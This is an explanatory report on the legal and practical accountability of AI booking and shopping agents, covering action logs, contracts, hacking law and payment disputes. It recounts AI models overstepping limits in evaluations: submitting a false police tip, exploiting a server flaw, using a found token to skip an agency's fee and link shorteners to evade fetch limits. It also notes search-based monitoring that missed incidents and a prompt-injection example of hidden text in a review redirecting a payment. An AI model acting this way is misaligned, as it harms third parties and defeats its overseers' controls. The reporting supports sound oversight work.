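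Limiting access can also reduce the risk. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each party only the detail and records it needs, and releasing identifiable records only on request and for a compelling reason. In the Lisbon dispute, the card issuer could receive these nine entries and nothing about the user's other trips. A Merkle proof would let the issuer check that all nine came from the provider's log.

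Some users will prefer no log. A provider can still watch for problems as they happen, since that doesn't require storage, but those users will have less evidence if a booking goes wrong.

### A false tip that nobody noticed for 72 days

A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

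Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's account. Its instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

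Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. The police said the company told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), but Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

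Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. So two organizations had a record of the event for more than two months without knowing it. The tip was anonymous, so if Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, the police might never have learned that an AI model wrote it.

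The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The report covers four kinds of behavior on real websites:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
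- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on which pages Claude could fetch

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. On one government site, Claude submitted forms when it should have stopped before submitting them. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 avoided a state agency's charge for database access by using a token it had found through the agency's public dashboard. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that Claude seemed to have been writing example content for the police form, not trying to mislead anyone.

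The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also built a tool that blocked every described case in testing, though catching known cases is easier than catching new ones.

Anthropic's earlier investigation of the break-ins shows that a search can miss incidents. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts the search had left out, which came from tests that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the wider search had found no other incident as serious.

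It found the police tip 19 days after that report. A search for break-ins could easily miss a model that fills in a public form, because visitors are meant to use the form. Reviewers' findings depend on what they choose to look for, and here the company was reviewing its own models. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure in October but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

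Most shoppers won't read their agent's log either, and they shouldn't have to. Software outside the model could compare the dates in entries 1 and 9 as soon as the hotel's confirmation arrived, and alert the user if they differed. The hotel might still agree to move the booking to the right week at 14:01 on 1 March, but it might have no room left by 14 May.

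## Whose act it is in law: contracts, bookings and submitted data

If a user asks for a hotel room from 14 to 17 May and their AI agent books another week, the law will usually still treat the user as the one who made the contract with the hotel. An AI agent isn't a legal person. It can't own money, owe a debt or appear in court, so the law has to treat its click on "Book" as somebody else's act. If the hotel refuses to move the booking, the user may argue that they never agreed to it.

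### Contracts made by software

American law dealt with part of this problem before AI agents existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute, is law in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or respond to an action without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent, in the latter case even if no person saw the terms.

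A booking is not void just because software made it. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures, and the federal E-SIGN Act accepts contracts made through electronic agents, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person being bound.

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any manner, for example with a login record or a signature. In their comments, the drafters treat an electronic agent as a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if it did.

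### Undoing a mistake

UETA has a correction right for people who make a slip online. Suppose the user books without an agent and clicks "21" by accident, on a site that gives them no chance to check the order. Section 10 lets them escape the booking if they:

- promptly tell the hotel about the error and that they didn't mean to be bound
- take reasonable steps to return anything they received
- have not used the room or benefited from it in some other way

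The hotel can't remove this right in its terms.

The right covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. In the Lisbon case, the user's own agent, not the user, made the error while dealing with the hotel's system. The user could argue that if the law treats the agent's click as the user's, it should treat the agent's error the same way. That argument is fair, but the wording doesn't plainly support it.

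Even if a court accepted the argument, the user would probably lose. The hotel's order summary showed "21 to 24 May, non-refundable" before the agent clicked "Book". That was an opportunity to correct the error, and the right exists only where the other side's system offers no such opportunity.

The user could rely on the ordinary law of mistake. An American court can release one party from a contract over a serious mistake if the other party had reason to know about it. A hotel that receives only an order for 21 May has no such reason, but it would if a signed mandate for 14 to 17 May came with the order. A mandate could therefore help the user even if the hotel's software never checked it.

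The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. The General Assembly endorsed it in December 2024. If the parties haven't agreed on a procedure, article 7 attributes the action to the person who uses the system to perform it, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this.

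Under Article 8, the hotel could not rely on the booking if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Both conditions are hard to meet for the Lisbon booking, because agent providers warn their users about mistakes, which makes a mistake easier to expect, and the hotel never saw the user's request.

The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. A hotel could also decide the question in advance, with terms that make the customer responsible for every order from their account. Businesses can negotiate over such clauses, but consumers rarely can. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting terms on automated contracts for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. For consumers, the European Law Institute adopted separate model rules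 on digital assistants in 2025.

### A tool or something like a human agent

UETA and the Model Law treat the agent as a tool of the person who uses it. Another approach is to compare it to a human agent, such as a travel agent or an assistant who books trips for an employer.

A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal, the person they act for, wants. They have apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has permission, whatever the principal privately intended. For example, if an employee has booked rooms at a hotel for years and one day books the wrong week, the employer normally has to pay.

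The Lisbon agent had no actual authority to book a non-refundable room for 21 to 24 May. Whether it had apparent authority depends on what the hotel received:

| What the hotel received | If the agent is a tool | If the agent is like a human agent |
|---|---|---|
| An order through the user's own login | The user is bound | The user is probably bound, since they gave the agent the login and the hotel saw no limit |
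| A token that permits the agent to "book rooms" | The user is bound | The user is bound, because the token gives apparent authority |
| A token or mandate for 14 to 17 May | The user is bound, unless a court releases them for the mistake | The user is not bound, because the hotel had notice of the limit |

The two approaches differ mainly in the last row, so applying the comparison with human agents would help users and hotels that adopt detailed tokens and mandates, but would do little for someone whose agent uses their login.

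Under either approach, a user who learns of an unauthorized booking and accepts its benefits has ratified it, which makes it binding. If the user discovers the error in April, says nothing and stays at the hotel from 21 May, they can't later refuse to pay.

American agency law does not currently accept AI agents as agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often follow, excludes computer programs and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. One practical reason is that a program can't pay compensation. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the other party, such as a hotel, and owes the principal loyalty and reasonable care. These duties mean little for a program unless they fall on the company that provides it.

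The legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law differently in *Governing AI Agents*. He draws on it, and on economics, to describe what tends to go wrong when one party acts for another, which doesn't require AI systems to be agents in the legal sense. The agent knows more than the principal, has discretion, and may serve someone else's interests, as when an AI agent books the $584 room because its provider earns a commission. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will transfer well, since payment and the threat of punishment may not influence an AI agent as they do a person.

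### A chatbot's promise

Courts have already rejected the idea that software is legally responsible for its own actions. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline did not accept applications after travel.

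Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot of the conversation. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also pointed out that another page on its site had the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know to trust one part of the site over another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

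*Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a company's own chatbot. If the Lisbon hotel's chatbot had described the room as refundable, the decision would support a claim against the hotel. It is less useful when the user's agent misreads a correct page, because the company that made the mistake isn't the one selling the room.

But Moffatt's claim was for careless misstatement, and an agent provider could face the same kind of claim. An agent might book the wrong week and then report "Booked: 14 to 17 May, refundable". If the user loses a chance to cancel because they trusted that message, they have an argument much like Moffatt's. The best evidence would be the message, compared with the hotel's confirmation.

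### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on consumer agents concerns access to a website rather than a mistaken purchase. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to label the agent so that Amazon could identify and block it. Amazon wrote to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, accusing it of hiding the agent's activity and breaching the store's Conditions of Use (Amazon, 2025), and sued in November.

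Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. For its CFAA claim, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continues. She called it a close question but found that Amazon would probably win. In her view, the user's permission was not enough because Amazon had refused its own (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The order would have barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy data it had obtained there, according to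 eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

The appeal turned on how Comet works. The law firm WSGR sets out the court's description, which comes to five steps:

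1. The user asks Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, to find an item on Amazon.
2. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
4. The servers send back directions for navigating the page.
5. The Assistant carries out those directions in the browser.

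In this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested another view, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters. He added that the case largely depended on finding the right analogy, in remarks carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August, the court threw out the injunction. It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced" it is. They also held that Perplexity did not gain access by receiving screenshots and returning directions. The California claim failed for the same reason, even though that statute defines access more broadly.

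Earlier cases reached different results. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the court held a company liable after its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, another court found no unauthorized access by a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but the judges gave more weight to the lack of a connection between the two companies' servers.

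The Ninth Circuit was also concerned that, because the CFAA is a criminal law too, a ruling for Amazon might have exposed users to prosecution for shopping with an agent. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the claim that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Tests such as *CAVEAT* lend some support to that concern, but a shopper's complaint about a worse deal is different from a website's objection to access by agents.

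### After the ruling

The court kept its decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. In a footnote, it also preserved Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary order, the court assessed only Amazon's chances of winning.

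According to FindLaw (2026), Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then shifted to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Proof that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's directly would undermine the factual basis of the August decision. On 20 September, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse agent, notifying Muse's users in a popup that an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

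That popup shows a drawback of the ruling for users. If they are the ones entering the store, they may also be the ones breaking its rules. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. Suing shoppers would make little business sense, but a retailer could cite its terms to close an account or refuse a refund.

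This reasoning may not cover agents that run in a remote browser, such as ChatGPT's cloud browser. When one of these agents opens a hotel's site, the request comes from the provider's side, which looks more like access by the provider, something the court did not find in Comet's case. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both advise that this design carries more legal risk. If two agents booked the same wrong room through the same account, a court might therefore say that the user accessed the site in one case and the provider did in the other.

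Neither answer would decide who pays for the room. In the August ruling, the court interpreted one word in a hacking statute and expressly set tort claims aside. A provider might cite the ruling to argue that the customer, not the company, made the mistake, but an injured customer could still argue that Perplexity had built its tool carelessly.

### When the provider is at fault

The user may owe the hotel $584 and still have a claim against the company whose agent chose the wrong week. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

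The word "used" means the law also applies to users. If an agent harms a third party, for instance by posting a false review of a hotel, the user can't defend themselves by blaming the software either.

AB 316 isn't limited to physical injury, so it can apply to purely financial loss. But it only removes a defense, and the user still needs a claim. California courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, particularly where the two sides have a contract, so the user would do better with a claim based on misrepresentation, consumer protection law or the contract with the provider.

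That contract will usually favor the provider, since companies such as Google and Anthropic say users are responsible for what the agent does. Consumers in the European Union have more protection, because an unfair term in a standard contract doesn't bind them. EU law on digital services also requires a service to perform as the contract describes and as consumers can reasonably expect. If an agent doesn't, the user can have the fault corrected, get some money back or leave the contract. Whether they can also recover the $584 depends on national law on damages.

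The EU's new Product Liability Directive sounds more promising than it is for shoppers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect without proof of carelessness. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a company can't exclude this liability in its terms. But it compensates only for some kinds of damage:

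| What a defective agent did | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Booked the wrong week, costing the user $584 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Ordered the wrong medicine, which made the user ill | Yes, for the injury and its costs |
| Permanently deleted the user's family photos | Yes, for the loss of personal data files |
| Deleted a self-employed user's client records | No, because the user kept them for work |
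| Sent the user's passport to a stranger | Not for the loss of privacy alone |

Where the directive does apply, its rules on evidence favor the user. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an action log. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A company that kept no log would have nothing to disclose, but it might struggle to rebut the user's account.

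### A room the user can't cancel

Shoppers in the EU can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This would let them undo many mistakes by agents, such as ordering a coat in the wrong size. But the right doesn't cover hotel rooms, rental cars, restaurant meals or leisure events booked for particular dates, because a trader may be unable to resell them at short notice. It also excludes plane and train tickets, so travelers can't use it to undo their agents' most expensive mistakes.

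Consumers in the United States have no general right to withdraw from online purchases, but there are exceptions for travel. Airlines must let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, or hold a fare for that long without payment, if the flight is at least a week away. California has a similar 24-hour rule for hotels in the state when the guest books at least 72 hours before check-in. An agent that books the wrong flight at 14:00 on 1 March could therefore do little damage if the user checks the confirmation that evening, but the Lisbon hotel doesn't have to offer a similar grace period.

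An EU consumer might also argue that an agent's order isn't binding because the order button was badly labelled. When an order creates a duty to pay, the button must make this clear with words such as "order with obligation to pay", or the consumer isn't bound. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking made through Booking.com, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the page. The rule makes no exception for agents, and a user who never saw the page hardly acknowledged the duty to pay, though traders could reasonably object that software doesn't need the warning.

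Several records would matter in this dispute. The image of the order page would show the button, the dates and the cancellation terms. The hotel's copy of any token or mandate would show whether it had notice of the right week. The original request and the wording of the approval prompt matter mainly against the provider, because the hotel saw neither. If the prompt showed "21 to 24 May, non-refundable" and the user approved it, the claim against the provider would be weak too. (The user may also dispute the card payment, under a separate set of rules.)

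### A false statement on a form

An agent that enters false information on an official form can make its user appear to have lied. In the United States, knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A user who gave the agent the right date of birth and didn't know it had entered a different one lacks the required intent. But a user who tells the agent to "put whatever gets this approved" and avoids looking at the result could not count on that defense, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

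Many forms also ask for a signature or a statement that the answers are true. Under UETA, an electronic signature requires a person's intent to sign. A user who asks an agent to complete and submit a tax form probably intends it to carry their signature, but it is less clear that they intend to certify an answer they have never seen. EU law sets a higher standard for "advanced" signatures, which require a key that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, keep under their sole control. If an agent can sign at any time without the user's approval, the signatures may no longer meet that standard.

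Some cases have no user whose intent can be examined. For example, nobody at Anthropic decided to send the Philadelphia police a false tip, so a law against knowingly making false reports would be hard to apply.

Innocent errors can still be expensive because civil consequences often don't depend on intent. In some US states, an insurer can cancel a policy over an important misstatement even if the customer made it honestly. For the wrong date of birth, life insurance usually has a milder rule, which reduces the payout to the amount that the premium would have bought at the correct age:

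adjusted payout = stated payout × (premium paid ÷ correct premium)

If the agent understated the user's age by five years, so that the user paid $40 a month instead of $50 for $200,000 of cover, the user's family would receive $160,000. The insurer might not notice the error until the claim, perhaps decades after the provider deleted its log.

Under UK law, the test is instead whether the customer took reasonable care. If they didn't, the insurer's remedy depends on whether they were careless or acted deliberately or recklessly. An insurer would say that a customer who let an agent submit an application without reading it was careless. A customer has a good answer to that claim if the agent displayed the correct date but submitted a different one.

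The outcome depends on the record of the date the user gave the agent, the completed form as it looked just before submission, and any evidence that the user saw the form. It also depends on who ticked the box confirming that the answers were true. A cautious agent would fill in the form and leave that box to the user, which would take a few seconds and produce much better evidence.

### Personal data sent to the wrong party

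Suppose the hotel asks for a copy of the user's passport, and the agent uploads it to another hotel with a similar name. Correcting the booking would not retrieve the copy. The user can ask the wrong hotel to delete it, and would usually have a right to this under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but they can't be sure that nobody has kept or shared it.

The GDPR generally doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so a user would not break it by sending their own passport, or their partner's, for a family trip. It can still apply to a company that provides the agent. If the company controls how the agent processes the data, it must take appropriate security measures. It may also have to report a leak to the regulator within 72 hours, and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The 72 hours start only when the company becomes aware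 of the leak, so an upload that nobody notices in a log triggers no deadline.

Someone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation, including for distress. The Court of Justice has held that the damage doesn't have to meet a threshold of seriousness, but the claimant must show that it is real. Fear that a stranger will misuse a passport can qualify if it is well founded. The GDPR therefore covers distress that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The provider can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible, for example because the user typed the wrong hotel's address.

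US law is patchier. California lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving financial loss, when a business's poor security exposes certain unencrypted data, including passport numbers. The user would have to show that poor security caused the disclosure, not just a mistaken choice between two similar names.

In either place, the case would depend on the address that received the file, the time of the upload, and any prompt asking the user for permission. A prompt reading "Send your passport to the hotel?" would favor the user, because it didn't show that the file was going to the wrong hotel, while a prompt that named the wrong hotel would favor the provider.

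## Who bears the loss when a payment is disputed

A user who made a binding contract for the wrong week may still get the $584 back by disputing the payment with their bank. In the United States, federal law limits how much the bank can make its customer pay, and the card networks' rules then determine whether the bank or the merchant bears the loss. Federal law treats credit and debit cards differently, so a shopper's grounds for disputing an agent's purchase depend on the type of card, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

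### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. It protects consumers against unauthorized transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if:

- someone other than the consumer initiated it
- that person had no actual authority to do so
- the consumer received no benefit from it

Federal rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, don't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device". This exclusion doesn't apply if the consumer had already told the bank that the person could no longer make transfers. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account. A debit card number saved in an agent's wallet would probably count as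 one.

The official commentary applies the exclusion to someone who lends a card to a relative or co-worker. If the borrower spends more than agreed, the cardholder is liable for all of it until the cardholder tells the bank to stop, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) by Chargeflow, which sells merchants help with payment disputes. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to AI, so a consumer who gives an agent credentials is presumed to have authorized its payments, even those outside the instructions. The Lisbon user would therefore probably be unable to recover $584 paid by debit card by claiming that the transfer was unauthorized.

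Could the user argue that an AI agent isn't a "person"? The regulation's definition covers people and organizations but doesn't mention software, and Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on the point in November 2026. But the argument doesn't clearly help the user:

- If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's Assistant, the user initiated the transfer.
- If the company behind the agent is the person who initiated it, the user gave that company access.
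- If no person initiated it, the transfer doesn't meet the first condition for being unauthorized.

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, another law firm's analysis, calls this a gap in consumer protection. In its example, a consumer asks for a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. The consumer probably can't dispute the payment as unauthorized, because the rule assumes that people either authorize a payment or don't. Regulation E also covers incorrect transfers, such as one for the wrong amount, but the Lisbon user's bank sent exactly the $584 that the hotel charged.

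A user who stops trusting an agent should tell the bank as well as the agent's provider. Disconnecting the agent in its app may stop further purchases, but under the exclusion, the user remains responsible for any the agent makes before the user notifies the bank. The bank may have to issue a new card number if it can't tell the agent's payments from the user's.

### How much a debit card customer can owe

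For a transfer that does count as unauthorized, the customer's share depends mainly on how quickly they report it. The limits are in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*:

| What happened | When the customer tells the bank | The most they can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Someone lost or stole the card or code | Within two business days of learning of it | $50 |
| Same | Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer | $500 |
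| Same | After those 60 days | Up to $500 for earlier transfers, plus all later ones until the bank hears |
| No lost or stolen card or code | Within those 60 days | Nothing |
| Same | After those 60 days | All later transfers until the bank hears |

To hold a customer liable for the higher amounts, the bank must show that earlier notice would have prevented the transfers. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a customer who learns on Monday that a thief has taken their debit card but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer owes $50 of the $100 and $450 of the $600, because the total can't exceed $500.

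A customer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card (Benton's example), doesn't raise these limits. The same principle should protect someone whose agent left a card number in an unprotected file. Card networks also typically promise customers zero liability for unauthorized debit card payments, with some exceptions. A bank that includes that promise in its account agreement has to honor it.

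A company that offers payments through an agent could take on some of a bank's duties. According to the Oklahoma Bankers Association (2022), the CFPB's view is that a payment app that doesn't hold the customer's account can have duties under Regulation E if it issues its own means of access, such as a login, and has no agreement with the customer's bank. An agent provider with the same arrangement might have to investigate its users' complaints about transfers. Regulation E's limits on customer liability still wouldn't require it to reimburse users for a wrong booking that the law treats as authorized.

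### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, has a broader test of authority. Use of a card is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use.

The Lisbon agent had no actual authority to book 21 to 24 May, but it may well have had apparent authority. According to Goodwin, the test for apparent authority is arguably broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its instructions.

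Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They don't have to show that the payment was unauthorized, so they can dispute the charge even if they admit that they sent the agent.

The claim over the wrong week looks weak because the hotel agreed to provide a non-refundable room for 21 to 24 May and is ready to provide it. Refusing to check in doesn't by itself undo a booking with clear cancellation terms, even if the user says they never accepted the room. The claim would be much stronger if the hotel had advertised a sea view and the room faced a car park.

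Some failures are harder to classify. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger might argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition of the purchase, but the airline sold the flights it advertised. Goodwin therefore expects the hardest arguments to be about details that nobody specified.

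Goodwin also warns that a shopper who merely dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to describe the dispute as a delivery problem. Stores could then cover losses caused by other companies' bad agents. The shopper may be sincere, because someone who asked for a blue coat and received a green one feels that the order went wrong.

A claim could also fail because it is late. The card issuer must receive notice within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the charge. Suppose the user pays on 1 March, the issuer sends the statement on 15 March, and the user discovers the mistake at the hotel desk on 14 May. The issuer must receive notice that same day. If it had sent the statement on 10 March, the deadline would have passed five days before the user discovered the mistake. Once the issuer receives notice on time, it has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve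 the complaint.

### When someone hijacks the agent

If a thief copies the user's card details from the agent's computer and buys a television, the purchase is ordinary fraud. The user never gave the thief access, so Regulation E limits a debit card customer's liability, and a credit card customer owes at most $50.

Liability is harder to assign when prompt injection causes the payment. Suppose text hidden in a hotel review causes the user's agent to pay $584 to a fake booking site. The bank can argue that the user gave the agent access and the agent made the payment. The user can reply that the attacker made it, using the agent as an instrument, and had no authority to do so. Both arguments fit the definition of an unauthorized transfer, and neither regulation's wording settles which is right.

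A bank might compare the case to a scam in which a caller persuades a customer to send money, since US banks often treat such payments as authorized. The comparison is imperfect because the scam victim chooses to make the payment, while the agent's user may be asleep when it is made. The user seems to be in a better position than in the Lisbon case, where no outsider contributed to the mistake.

If an agent uses a credit card to pay a fake booking site, the user can dispute the charge because the seller didn't provide the room. The user doesn't have to show that the payment was unauthorized. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, so they would have to rely on the card network's rules, which also cover undelivered services.

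### Payments in the EU and the UK

Under European payment law, a payment is authorized if the payer agreed to it in the way they had arranged with their bank or other payment company. Regulation 67 of the UK's version, the Payment Services Regulations 2017, lets someone else start a payment for the payer, so using an agent doesn't make the payment unauthorized.

In the EU and UK, banks must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50, or £35 in the UK, if a card or login was lost, stolen or misused, and can lose more if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. American debit customers don't face a gross negligence test, so a European who gave an unknown agent every password might be worse off than an American who did the same.

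The EU and UK also require strong customer authentication for many online payments. The bank must check two of the following: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For an online card payment, the bank must also tie the approval to the exact amount and payee.

In the Lisbon case, the user's phone might show "Hotel Example, $584". The payee and amount are correct, so the user could approve the payment without any sign that the dates are wrong. The bank would then have strong evidence that the user consented. The check would stop an attacker from changing the payee after approval, but the law doesn't require it to show what the customer is buying.

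EU law has one refund right that suits agent purchases better. If the payer didn't approve an exact amount in advance and the merchant charges more than the payer could reasonably expect, the payer can ask for the money back within eight weeks. A user who told an agent to book "a cheap room" could try to claim a refund on this basis after a $900 charge. The right wouldn't help if the agent booked the wrong week at an ordinary price.

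Authentication can also stop an agent from paying. Many online merchants authenticate buyers with 3-D Secure, which sends the card issuer up to 150 pieces of information about the buyer's device and behavior. FBT Gibbons explains that an agent running in a data center looks suspicious because it has no typing rhythm or screen activity. The issuer then asks for a code or fingerprint, the agent can't supply one, and the payment fails. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Reshmi Suresh of the payment processor Worldpay reports the same problem under European rules.

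One solution is to ask the user to approve the payment. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had completed live purchases in Europe with cards from more than 30 issuers, at merchants including the travel site lastminute.com. Every transaction used a Visa payment passkey.

The EU is replacing its payment rules with a directive, PSD3, and a new Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators reached a political agreement on both in November 2025, but neither applied a year later, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). Summaries of the agreed texts focus on bank-transfer scams and outsourcing, so the new rules may do little for disputes about agents. In the UK, the Treasury asked in July 2026 whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had published no response by mid-November.

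UK credit card customers can also hold the card company liable alongside the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, if the item or service was priced above £100 and up to £30,000. A $584 room falls in that range, but the Lisbon hotel didn't break the contract.

### From complaint to chargeback

Chargebacks come from the card networks' rules, which sit apart from these laws. A dispute over the Lisbon room would go roughly like this:

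1. The user complains to the card issuer.
2. The issuer puts the complaint into one of the network's categories.
3. The issuer credits the user and claims the money from the hotel's bank, which takes it from the hotel.
4. The hotel accepts the loss or sends evidence that the charge was valid.
5. The issuer reviews the evidence. If the two sides still disagree, the network can decide.

The dispute category largely determines what the hotel must prove. If the user says they didn't authorize the purchase, the issuer will probably use the fraud category for online payments (Visa 10.4 or Mastercard 4837). If the user says the agent bought the wrong thing, the issuer may use Visa's 13.3, for purchases that are "not as described", or Mastercard's broader 4853. Neither network's public guide has a code for an agent's mistake, according to *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter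 from TinyFish, a company that builds web agents.

The merchant normally bears the loss from a fraudulent online sale made without authentication. A completed 3-D Secure check moves that loss to the card issuer. The same usually applies when a registered agent pays with a token from a card network's program. Both shifts cover only fraud, so a hotel could still lose a dispute about the room even if the booking passed every identity check.

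Merchants often answer a fraud claim by showing that the order came from the customer's own device and internet address. This evidence is less useful when an agent placed the order, because an order from a remote browser may instead show the address of a server that thousands of other customers use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) warns that without an accepted way to prove a user's authorization, merchants are likely to apply fraud controls that block agents.

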